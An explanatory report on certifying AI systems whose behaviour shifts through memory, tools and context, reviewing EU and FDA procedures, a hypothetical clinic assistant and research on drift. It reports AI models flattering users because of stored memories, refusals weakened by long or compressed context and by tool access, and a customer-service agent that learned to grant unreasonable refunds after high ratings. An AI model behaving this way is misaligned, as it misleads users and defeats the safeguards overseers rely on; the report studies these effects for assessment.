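# Certifying AI systems whose behaviour depends on memory, tools and context

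## What does certification establish, and what can change in an AI system afterwards?

Certification lets people rely on a product they have not examined themselves. A hospital buying an infusion pump, for example, checks that an assessor has compared the pump with published requirements and found that it meets them. The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) extends this approach to artificial intelligence, and in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies its own version to medical software.

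Certification developed around products that stay much the same after testing, but many AI systems do not. An assistant built on a language model may keep notes between conversations, search a folder of documents that staff revise every week, and operate other software. Its behaviour can therefore change even when the underlying model stays exactly the same, so it is unclear how much anyone can still infer from the initial approval six months later.

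### Requirements, evidence and an identified product

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) is an international standard that defines the terms assessors use across industries. It defines conformity assessment as a demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements. The assessment may cover a product, process, design or person. The requirements may come from a law, standard or technical specification, and they may be detailed or general.

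Assessors choose what to examine and determine its characteristics by testing, inspecting or auditing it. They then review whether that work was suitable and adequate, and decide whether it demonstrates that the requirements have been met. If it does, they issue a statement saying so, called an "attestation". Every attestation has a scope, which is the range of objects or characteristics it covers. An attestation provides assurance but does not by itself create a contractual or legal guarantee.

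The standard distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or results is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. This distinction matters for software that changes. Verification might confirm, for instance, that a system answered 940 of 1,000 test questions correctly in March. For a buyer who will use the system in October, that result makes similar performance plausible at most, and even this assumes that the system has not changed in any relevant way since March.

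### Who issues the certificate

In ISO/IEC vocabulary, the term for a statement that a product meets requirements depends on who makes it. A supplier issues a declaration about its own product, while a body that is independent of the supplier and has no interest as a user issues a certification. Everyday usage is looser, and *certificate* here means any formal finding that a system meets stated requirements, including FDA marketing authorisations.

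The AI Act uses both self-assessment and assessment by an outside body. It distinguishes the provider, which places a system on the market or puts it into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. The Act requires conformity assessment only for systems it classes as high-risk, and the European Commission's *Article 43* sets out the route for each field. In most of the fields the Act lists, including recruitment and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system without an outside body. A provider of biometric systems may choose either route if it has fully applied the official European standards or specifications. Otherwise it must use an outside assessor.

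AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices, goes through the procedure in that law, which also covers the AI Act's requirements. Legislators amended this route in July 2026. The new text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds an assessment of the provider's quality management system. It also makes clear that a high-risk AI component does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to involve a third party. The same amendment postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so there is little practical experience so far.

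Under self-assessment, or "internal control", the provider checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the legal requirements and checks its design and development process (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*). It then draws up a declaration of conformity, which must identify the system it covers. The provider must keep the declaration for ten years after the system reaches the market (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 47 EU Declaration of Conformity*).

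The outside assessor is a "notified body", an organisation that a national authority has designated for the work. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can demand further tests, run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory, and as a last resort obtain access to the trained model and its parameters. It also carries out periodic audits, during which it may test the system again. The provider has to report changes that could affect compliance, and a separate legal test determines when such a change requires a fresh assessment. The certificate must contain the conclusions, any conditions for its validity and "the data necessary for the identification of the AI system". Annex VII does not list these data. A model number would be enough to identify a pump, but for an AI system with a memory, the choice of identifying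 data largely determines what the certificate covers.

In the United States, a government agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether to authorise a device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes three risk classes, which largely determine the route to authorisation. Most moderate-risk devices go through "510(k)" notification, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent in intended use, technology and performance to one already legally on the market. A novel device of low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, and a high-risk device needs premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, most of them through 510(k), so authorisation usually establishes that a device is sufficiently similar to an earlier one.

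According to the Congressional Research Service, FDA evaluates a device at a point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged in use. A manufacturer that wants to change the device generally files again, unless FDA has authorised a plan for that change in advance.

### The parts of an agent

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a system that breaks a goal into steps, calls external software, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes things outside itself (sending an email, editing a database) and adjusts its plan to the results. The paper also separates the model from the system around it. One company may train the language model and another may build the agent, each with its own legal duties. Assessing only the model therefore leaves most of the agent unexamined.

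In a hypothetical example, a general practice installs an AI agent that reads patients' messages, suggests how soon a doctor should see each patient, drafts replies, searches the practice's own documents and keeps notes on patients and staff. The model's weights stay fixed because nobody ever retrains or replaces it.

Suppose the assistant holds whatever certificate its market requires, which is a big assumption in the United States. Purely administrative support software isn't a device under FDA's definition, but advising patients about urgency would probably make the assistant one. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that FDA had authorised any generative AI device by June 2026. MedTech Dive still knew of none in regulated use after FDA released a discussion paper on such devices that August.

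Seven parts of an agent like this affect its behaviour. The intervals in the table are typical, but practice varies a lot between products.

| Part | What it is | Who can change it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, learned in training, that encode the model's core abilities | The model's developer | Every few months for many commercial models; never in the clinic assistant |
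| System prompt | Standing instructions that precede every conversation | The agent's provider, often the deployer too | At any time, in minutes |
| Context window | The text the model is working on now: instructions, conversation, documents, tool results | Users, tools and the agent itself | At every step |
| Persistent memory | Information the agent stores in one session and uses in later ones | The agent itself; staff with editing rights | Many times a day |
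| Retrieval store | Documents the agent can search | The deployer's staff, or an automatic feed | Daily to monthly |
| Tool catalogue | External programs and services the agent is able to call | Provider and deployer; each tool's owner can alter the tool itself | Irregularly, sometimes without notice |
| Safeguards | Filters, permission limits, points where a person must approve an action | Provider and deployer | Irregularly |

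The other parts of the system exert much of their influence through the context window. A stored note, retrieved document or tool result affects an answer only after the software copies it into the window, where the model treats it as part of its input. A few lines of stored text can therefore change the behaviour of a system whose weights took months to train.

A system's *mutable state* is everything that can change after approval and affects its behaviour. Its *effective behaviour* is what the deployed system actually does, given both its model and its current state.

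### Why fixed weights do not fix behaviour

Two equations capture the situation. Let $x_t$ be the request that arrives at step $t$, $s_t$ the mutable state at that moment and $y_t$ the output. Then

$$y_t = f(x_t, s_t)$$

$$s_{t+1} = g(s_t, x_t, y_t, e_t)$$

where $e_t$ stands for outside events, such as an administrator editing a setting or a supplier altering a tool. The function $f$ turns a request and a state into an output. The function $g$ is the rule by which the state moves on.

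Freezing the weights fixes $f$, but the state $s$ can still change. The same request $x$ on day 0 and day 180 produces $f(x, s_0)$ and $f(x, s_{180})$, which are the same only if the state has not changed or the change doesn't affect that request. For example, suppose a system has one bit of memory, which is 0 at delivery and becomes 1 when any user first asks for shorter answers. The system writes a page when the bit is 0 and a line when it is 1, so the same question gets a different answer after the bit changes, even though the weights are the same.

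The output $y_t$ is also an argument of $g$. If the clinic assistant wrongly summarises a patient's history and saves the summary, the mistake becomes part of the state and can affect every later answer about that patient. In a system without memory, the mistake would not carry over to later conversations.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so strictly speaking $f$ yields a spread of possible outputs, and two answers to the same question may differ only by chance. Drift in effective behaviour is a lasting shift in that spread away from the baseline measured at the original assessment. It is distinct from "data drift", a familiar worry in medical AI, which the FDA's glossary defines as a change in the data a deployed model receives, for instance because the patient population has aged. In the notation above, data drift changes the mix of $x$ and can occur in a system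 with no mutable state.

The FDA's 2019 discussion paper *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* defines a *locked* algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. Its examples include decision trees and static look-up tables. An *adaptive* algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process with two stages. The algorithm first learns, for example from new cases, and an update then puts the new version into service. After the update, the same input may produce a different output than before.

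Whether the clinic assistant is locked depends on what counts as the input. The model is locked, apart from some randomness, if the input is everything in the context window, including stored notes, but the assistant is not locked if the input is only the patient's message. The second reading seems better, because a doctor who asks whether the assistant still gives the same advice is thinking of the patient's message. The FDA glossary supports this reading. It says a locked model does not change with use because its "parameters or configuration cannot be updated", which would be an odd way to describe a growing memory. However, the glossary has no legal force and expressly states that it is not guidance.

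The assistant does not fit well in the adaptive category either. FDA had in mind updates that a person or an automated process typically validates. A note in persistent memory takes effect as soon as the software retrieves it, usually without validation. Yet such notes fit a device to the local patient population or to one physician's preferences, which are the purposes the 2019 paper gives for adaptation.

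EU law uses a looser term, "adaptiveness after deployment", in the AI Act's definition of an AI system. Nannini and colleagues interpret this as covering learning within the context window, the accumulation of memory and adjustment to feedback. They note that, as of early 2026, the Commission's AI Office had issued no guidance on agents.

### Four sources of change

The provider may ship an update, such as a revised system prompt, a stricter filter or, where the weights are not frozen, a new model version. The provider knows about the change, chooses its date and can test it first. Existing change procedures suit this case best.

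Changes can also come from third parties. Nannini and colleagues list the outside systems that common agents interact with. A customer service agent, for example, relies on a customer database, a ticketing system, a payment gateway and an email service, and the owner of any of these may change it for reasons unrelated to the agent. The amended AI Act, in the text from the Future of Life Institute, requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of models, tools and services to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs in order to comply. The rule exempts publicly available tools and components, other than general-purpose AI models, under a free and open-source licence, so a provider that builds on an exempt tool has to watch for changes itself.

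Deployers can reconfigure a system after it is certified. The clinic might add local instructions, upload a new protocol, connect another tool or remove an approval step. The provider may never hear of these changes, and whoever at the clinic makes them may not think of them as modifying a certified product.

The remaining source of change is ordinary use. Receptionists correct the assistant, doctors state preferences, patients describe their histories, and the assistant records some of this in its memory. In the equations, updates, supplier changes and reconfiguration all enter through $e_t$, but $x_t$ and $y_t$ can keep changing the state without any outside event. These changes have no release date or version number, and often no single step would seem worth reporting.

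### The clinic assistant, first day and sixth month

On its first day, the assistant has an empty memory and a retrieval store of 140 documents from the medical practice. Its three tools let it read the appointment calendar, read a summary of the patient's record and save a draft reply for a nurse to approve. A 61-year-old man writes that his chest has felt tight on the stairs since last week. The assistant finds the practice's chest pain protocol, marks the message for a same-day appointment and drafts a reply, which the nurse sends.

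Six months later the weights are the same, as a checksum would prove. The provider has rewritten the system prompt to make replies shorter. The company that runs the records system has changed its summaries, which now leave out medicines the patient has stopped taking. The practice manager has connected a booking tool and lets the assistant send routine replies without a nurse. The retrieval store contains both a revised chest pain protocol and the old one, which nobody deleted. Persistent memory holds some 4,000 notes. One records that a senior doctor wants patients with stable symptoms on exertion seen in the Thursday heart clinic. Another, which the assistant wrote, records that this patient's last two chest complaints turned out to be acid reflux.

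The same man sends the same message. This time the assistant classes it as routine, books him for Thursday, four days away, and sends the reply itself.

The new answer may be dangerous, or it may be better informed than the old one if the doctor's preference is sound and the note about reflux is accurate. Neither inspecting the weights nor repeating the original tests on a fresh copy with an empty memory would show which is true. If the first-day certificate identifies the assistant by provider, product name and model version, it still matches the system now in use.

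## How much do memory, tools and long context change an AI system's behaviour?

Researchers have run many experiments that resemble the hypothetical clinic assistant. They keep the model fixed, change its state and compare how it handles the same request. The differences are often large, but they vary a lot between models, and some changes of state make a system safer. A headline figure from this literature therefore means little unless the reader knows how the experiment was designed.

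### Long conversations

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions from existing tests into pieces. One was a school arithmetic problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs. In the single-turn condition, the model got the whole problem at once. In the multi-turn condition, the user first asked only how long the boy would take to get ready, then gave his hourly rate, the target and the rate of melting in later messages, with at most one fact in each. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, played the user. The other tasks were writing code, querying databases, calling software functions, describing tables and summarising documents.

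The team tested 15 models, with ten runs per instruction and condition, and simulated more than 200,000 conversations. Every model scored lower in multi-turn conversations than in single-turn ones, by 39% on average. As a control, the team put all the pieces of an instruction into one message as a bulleted list. Models kept 95.1% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

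The study also separates two ways of getting worse. If $S$ is the set of scores from repeated runs of one instruction, on a scale of 0 to 100, then

$$A = P_{90}(S), \qquad U = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S)$$

where $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles. $A$ ("aptitude") is roughly the best the model can do, and $U$ ("unreliability") is the gap between its good runs and its bad ones. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. In multi-turn conversations, the best and worst runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points. The models could mostly still do the tasks, but much less dependably, which is awkward for an assessor who runs each test once. Turning the models' random choice of words down to its minimum didn't solve the problem either: a gap of around 30 points remained in the two models that the team tried this on.

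Laban and colleagues attribute the effect to models answering too early, filling the gaps with assumptions and then relying on their own wrong answers. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that the model misreads what the user wants and that its underlying ability is intact. The cause matters for choosing a remedy but matters less for a certificate, since the user gets the worse answer either way.

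Few people reveal a task one fact at a time, and the researchers concede that the test can look adversarial. However, a smaller experiment with two models found the same effect when the information came in only two messages. The simulated user was also unusually cooperative, because it always supplied everything the model needed eventually and never changed its mind. The researchers therefore think losses in real use are probably larger.

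The drop from single-turn to multi-turn scores has shrunk somewhat in newer models. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33%, though some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming. A separate group, Li, Li and colleagues, reran the test on five models in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026), using a scale from 0 to 1. The gap between single-turn and multi-turn scores ranged from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for the small open model Qwen3-14B, with the much older GPT-4o at 0.193. Grok 4.5 had the best single-turn score but not the smallest gap. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found similar results in systems that search a document store. Retrieval improved the answers, but the multi-turn loss persisted, and single-turn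 scores did not predict its size.

Li and colleagues then tested how much a model's own earlier replies cause the trouble. They replayed finished conversations with the user's messages unchanged, but replaced every earlier reply from the model with the word "Acknowledged". Scores rose by only 0.027 on average, but they rose by 0.223 on function-calling tasks and fell by 0.133 on coding tasks. On tasks that a model either passes or fails, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into passes and 195 of 1,329 passes into failures. This is direct evidence that a system's own outputs can change its later behaviour. It also suggests that wiping the history at regular intervals, an obvious remedy, would make performance worse on some tasks.

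Training can help more. *Found in Conversation* (2026) recovered 75 to 100% of the multi-turn loss in several open models on arithmetic problems. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, reduced the loss by training a model to keep short running notes instead of rereading the whole conversation. Both methods change the weights, so a provider could use them to produce a better model for assessment but not to repair a system it had already certified.

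### Refusals in long contexts

Assessors also want to know whether safeguards hold when the context is long. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Refusals Fail* using AgentHarm, a set of tasks that ask an agent with simulated tools to do something harmful in several steps, such as spreading disinformation. They padded the context with up to 200,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) of material the task did not need, and recorded how often four models refused.

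Padding changed refusal rates in both directions. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful requests without padding and about 40% with the longest padding. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to the body, so the size of the fall is unclear. GPT-5 refused at a very high rate, and padding did not reduce it.

A rise in refusals did not necessarily mean that a model had become safer. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless versions of the tasks fell from 80% to 40% over the same range, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. These models seem to have lost track of the tasks entirely, and the researchers suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. An assessor who tracked only the refusal rate would have recorded GPT-4.1-nano as getting safer.

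Software that manages long contexts can also weaken refusals. Some systems save space by using a second network, an encoder, to compress the text before the model processes it. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) compared refusals with and without this step. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, compression reduced Mistral-7B's refusal rate from 42.9% to 31.5%. The models still refused almost no safe requests, so a test using only everyday requests would not have revealed the change. The tests covered small open models, and Mistral-7B refused fewer than half of the harmful requests even without compression.

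### Memory and user profiles

Much of the research on memory concerns *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter its user when it should not. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) has some of the most realistic data, collected from 38 students at US colleges who used a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. The students averaged 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens of conversation.

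The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic if it did not hint that the poster was at fault. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a short memory profile that a language model had written from that history.

In three of the five models, the profiles had much more effect than the full conversation histories they came from. The profiles raised the rate of sycophantic responses by an estimated 45 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 in GPT-4.1 Mini, while the full histories raised it by 12, 2 and 4 points respectively. In Llama 4 Scout, however, full histories raised the rate by 25 points and profiles made no significant difference. That model also became more agreeable after long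 stretches of text unrelated to the user. Neither histories nor profiles had a significant effect on GPT-5.1, the newest of the five.

The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and the researchers think this instruction may have affected these figures more than the facts about the user did. Llama 4 Scout produced gibberish with 38% of the students' histories, which the team had to exclude, so its result is based only on the rest.

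Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, give a reason to doubt that newer models have outgrown the problem, as the GPT-5.1 results might suggest. They generated a short conversation for each of 598 questions on science, medicine and moral judgement, in which a user voices a plausible misconception. The model later gets the question with either the full chat history or whatever a commercial memory product has extracted from it. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2. Sycophancy here is the share of questions on which the model switches to the user's wrong answer, out of those it got right with no history.

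| What GPT-5.2 received from the earlier conversation | Moral questions | Science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Full chat history | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Memories from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Memories from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

With Mem0, accuracy on the moral questions fell from 94.8% to 55.7%, barely better than guessing between two options. Mem0 added an average of only 1.3 memories, or 47 tokens, to each of these questions. Bensal and colleagues attribute most of the effect to extraction. The software stores what the user believes and tends to drop the assistant's objections, so the model later receives the misconception without the correction. This fits Jain and colleagues' findings, since in both studies a summary of the user did more harm than the raw conversation for most models.

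The same mechanism can also help. When the simulated user had the right answer, stored memories corrected the model's answers to 72 to 87% of the moral questions it had originally got wrong. When the user admitted a mistake during the conversation, sycophancy with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Memory made the models follow the user more closely, which is good or bad depending on whether the user is right. Likewise, the clinic assistant's note about acid reflux improves triage if it is accurate and makes it worse if it isn't.

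In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models short lists of stored facts about a user, ten on average, followed by a question that called for an impartial answer. The median model failed on about 97% of the sycophancy cases. A second set of cases tested whether models brought facts from one part of a user's life into answers to unrelated questions, and the median failure rate was 53%. GPT-5.2 did best, failing on 59% of the sycophancy cases and 4% of the second set.

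The researchers used a search procedure to find combinations of memory and question that made models fail, and counted a case as a failure if any one of three attempts went wrong, so these results don't estimate how often a deployed assistant fails. The controls are more informative. Giving a model another user's memories cut the intrusions by a factor of 2 to 12, and switching memory off substantially reduced sycophancy, so the stored facts caused much of both problems.

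PersistBench also shows that a strict memory filter can reduce sycophancy but remove most of the benefit of having a memory. When the researchers let through only memories that closely matched the question, the average sycophancy failure rate fell from 88% to 14%. But on questions where the models needed a stored fact, such as a user's stated preference, the failure rate rose from 20% to 97%.

### Agents that learn from experience

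The memories in those studies concern the user. Some agents also store lessons from their own work to do better next time. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects safety. Some of its experiments retrain the model and so fall outside the question here, but others leave the weights unchanged.

In one of these, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of software repair tasks and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it to write malicious code, with and without those notes in its context. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes and 54.4% with them, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Nothing in the repair work was harmful, and nobody had tampered with the notes. However, the main comparison did not test unrelated text of the same length. Hadeliya and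 colleagues found that padding alone can shift refusals, so the length of the notes may explain part of the fall.

Another experiment used 40 invented cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each came with a record of past actions and their ratings that made some shortcut look attractive. In one medical case, the record led Gemini 2.5 Pro to reassure a patient with a gunshot wound and suggest deep breathing. The average rate of unsafe responses across seven models was 71.8% with the record and zero without it. GPT-5 did best, but still badly. The researchers wrote the records to be misleading, so the result is evidence that a bad record can mislead a strong model, but it gives little information about how often such records arise.

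In one case, the researchers let the history develop by itself. A simulated customer service agent handled 100 rounds of requests, and the team tested it on ten fixed queries after every tenth round. Its safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had shortly before granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds please customers. The test used only one model and ten queries, so it is closer to a case study than a measurement. Still, it is a reason not to assume that behaviour changes gradually, because an assessor who checked at rounds 30, 40 and 50 would have found nothing wrong.

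When the researchers told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

What happens over hundreds or thousands of interactions? Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, offers figures on this. The paper proposes an Agent Stability Index for systems in which several agents work together:

$$\text{ASI} = 0.30\,C + 0.25\,T + 0.25\,I + 0.20\,B$$

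Here $C$ is the consistency of responses, $T$ the stability of tool use, $I$ the coordination between agents and $B$ a group of warning signs that includes new kinds of error and the need for human correction. Each is the average of three measures, and a value of 1 means perfect stability. The index compares an agent's recent work with its first 20 interactions. An agent counts as drifting when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. Rath reports that early signs of drift appear after a median of 73 interactions, and that task success in drifting systems falls from 87.3% to 50.6%.

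These numbers come from a simulation. Rath modelled 847 workflows using assumed "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude models, and took the correct answers from the simulation's own parameters. Some passages in the discussion read as though the data came from working systems in financial services, but the methods section describes no such systems. The rate of decline therefore reflects the simulation's assumptions. The index may be useful as a list of things to monitor, but the 73 interactions and the 42% fall in success are not evidence about real agents, so they are not a sound basis for setting the interval between assessments.

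### Tools and scaffolding

When the clinic connected its booking tool, the assistant could act on a judgement it had previously only expressed. Several 2026 papers find that models apply their safety training less consistently when they can act through tools.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts, comparing what each did in plain chat with what it did when it could call a tool. Some models refused a request in words but made the tool call anyway. In the worst case, a model made the call for 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. In general, chat refusals were a poor guide to whether a model would use tools safely. In four of the five models, the internal signal behind refusals was weaker during tool selection. Restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in most models, so something else about having tools must also contribute.

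*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports an effect in the same direction on three sets of harmful requests that include images. It attributes the effect partly to tool results piling up in the context, which makes the original harmful request less prominent. Showing the model the request and image again just before its final answer restored some of the refusals.

*Scaffolding*, the software that organises a model's steps, also affects behaviour and can make a system much safer. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a structure called MOSAIC, which adds a separate step for reasoning about safety and makes refusal an action the agent can take. Refusals of harmful tasks rose from 0% to over 90% in both models, and both still completed nearly all of the harmless tasks. The 0% partly reflects the original set-up, which had no refusal mechanism.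 In the agent set-up that Hadeliya and colleagues used, GPT-5 already refused most harmful requests. The tasks may differ, but the contrast is a good reason to specify the surrounding software when quoting a refusal rate for GPT-5.

Shao and colleagues found an effect in the other direction when they let an automatic procedure improve a coding system's workflow over 20 rounds, with performance as the only goal. The refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, even though the winning design looks harmless. It generates three answers and picks the best one. Refusals fell because the selection step favoured detailed, working programs, including harmful ones. The underlying model, Qwen2.5-72B, was the same throughout.

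In a further test, agents wrote a small tool during one task and reused it in a later, more sensitive one. Across eight models and 25 cases, 65.5% of the later runs were unsafe. The test did not compare these agents with ones that started afresh, so it doesn't show how much reusing a tool changed the rate of unsafe runs. In one example close to the clinic's situation, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

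### What developers have said about deployed products

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT users and validated their doubts and anger. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The main cause was a change in training, which altered the model's weights. But OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that user memory may make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no definitive evidence. Later experiments by Jain and colleagues and by Bensal and colleagues support that suspicion, at least for some models and some kinds of memory.

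OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows longer. For example, ChatGPT may correctly give a hotline number when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might offer an answer that breaks its own rules. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reported that ChatGPT's ability to refer to earlier conversations makes it even harder to keep safeguards consistent. OpenAI did not publish how often safeguards failed or after how many messages. Its account is still probably the best evidence that the effect is not confined to laboratory tasks, because it is a developer's description of its own product in use by millions of people.

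OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* has since described a model update that cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80%. In 2026 the company also used stored context as a safeguard. ChatGPT now carries short summaries of safety-relevant information from one conversation to the next, because some warning signs emerge only across several conversations. OpenAI reports that on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, this improved safe responses by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. Users showed no meaningful preference either way in everyday chats. Assessing a fresh copy of such a system, with no history, would underestimate its safety.

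### How far the results carry

Most of these experiments use short histories. Bensal and colleagues built each memory from a conversation of at most four turns per side, and the longest run that Shao and colleagues describe for an agent with memory has 100 simulated rounds. The longest real record is the two weeks of student conversations, but the researchers tested the models afterwards on dilemmas that the students had not raised. None of the studies followed a working system for months. The clinic assistant has 4,000 notes and half a year of use, well beyond anything they measured. Its behaviour might shift more than that of the systems in these studies as errors accumulate, or less if accurate notes outnumber the bad ones.

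Several groups, using different models and methods, have found large differences in behaviour, so an assessor cannot assume that unchanged weights mean unchanged behaviour. A certificate should also name the memory software as well as the model, because the choice of software can more than double the error rate. GPT-5.2 gave in to the user on 18% of moral questions with one memory product and 41% with another.

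The studies don't show how fast a system's behaviour changes over time, so an assessor can't use them to decide whether a certificate should last three months or three years. They compare a system with and without some addition to its state, or before and after a brief period of use. The size of the difference depends heavily on the model, the memory software and the task.

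## Why can a test of a fresh system fail to predict a used one?

The experiments so far compare states that researchers already had. An assessor who tests the clinic assistant before delivery has a harder problem, because most of the states that matter do not exist yet. The test measures how often the assistant fails on certain requests while its memory is empty. Anything the certificate implies about month six is an inference from that result, and statistics can bound the error in that inference.

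### The transfer bound

Let $\ell(x, s)$ be the expected loss when request $x$ arrives while the system is in state $s$, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simplest case it is the probability of a failure, such as classing an urgent message as routine. A test draws pairs of requests and states from one distribution, $P_{test}$, and real use draws them from another, $P_{deploy}$. The average losses are

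$$R_{test} = \mathbb{E}_{P_{test}}[\ell(x,s)], \qquad R_{deploy} = \mathbb{E}_{P_{deploy}}[\ell(x,s)]$$

and the gap between them obeys

$$|R_{deploy} - R_{test}| \le TV(P_{test}, P_{deploy}), \qquad TV(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event $A$. An event can be any set of request-state pairs. If 30% of test messages concern children but only 10% of real ones do, the distance is at least 0.2. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no pairs in common.

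The inequality holds because the distance is also the smallest share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. Since no single pair can have a loss above 1, moving 20% of the probability changes the average loss by at most 0.2. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) gives a formal proof, and *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) credits the bound to work by Ben-David and colleagues in 2010. The bound assumes that what counts as a failure stays the same. If a new guideline changes which chest complaints are urgent, the old answers may become wrong even if the requests and states are identical, and the bound needs an extra term.

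Suppose that every test trial used an empty memory and that no session in month six does. An empty memory then has probability 1 in the test and 0 in deployment, so the distance is 1. The bound limits the gap to 1, which is true of any two failure rates. No better analysis of the same data would help, because an assistant that behaves identically in every state and one that always fails once it has a memory would both pass every fresh test.

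*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) also argues that a test that finds no harmful outputs sets no upper limit on the harm rate in deployment without an assumption that links the two. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) calls such links "transport assumptions" and warns that audits do not test them.

The used assistant may still be as good as the fresh one, like the models in the previous section that memory barely affected, but testing only the fresh one cannot show that.

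Apart from any difference in the system's state, the requests in a test can differ from those in real use. Kaur compared two standard sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of text similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 with one another but about 0.06 with the real queries. The real queries were mostly ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble deliberate attacks.

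Nobody can calculate the distance exactly. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) notes that total variation tends to be very large and is hard to estimate from finite samples. Free-text memory makes this worse because two clinics' notes will almost never match word for word. To get a distance below 1, an assessor has to sort memories into classes and assume that the failure rate measured on some members of a class applies to the others. All the calculations below depend on that assumption.

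### The clinic assistant in numbers

Suppose the provider runs 3,000 independent trials on fresh copies of the assistant, using messages typical of real patients, and none fails. After $n$ clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With $n = 3{,}000$ this gives 0.1%, or one failure in a thousand messages, which looks like a strong result.

Suppose also that in 80% of the clinic's sessions the assistant retrieves nothing from memory and everything else matches the test conditions. In the other 20% it retrieves kinds of notes that no test included. If $r$ is the unknown failure rate in those sessions, then

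$$R_{deploy} = 0.8\,R_{fresh} + 0.2\,r \le 0.8 \times 0.001 + 0.2 \times 1 \approx 0.20$$

The bound has risen from 0.1% to 20%. Running a million more fresh trials would hardly lower it, because nearly all of it comes from the 20% of sessions that nobody has tested. By contrast, 300 clean trials with the missing kinds of memory would limit $r$ to about 1% and bring the overall bound down to 0.28%. (The confidence would fall to 90%, since two separate 95% bounds now both have to hold.)

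A failure rate of 20% is very unlikely. An experienced assessor might judge that notes could not plausibly push $r$ above 2%, which gives an overall bound of about 0.5%. That judgement could be sensible, but it would account for more than four fifths of the bound, and a reader who saw only "3,000 trials, no failures" would not know that the certificate relied on it.

### What it costs to cover the states

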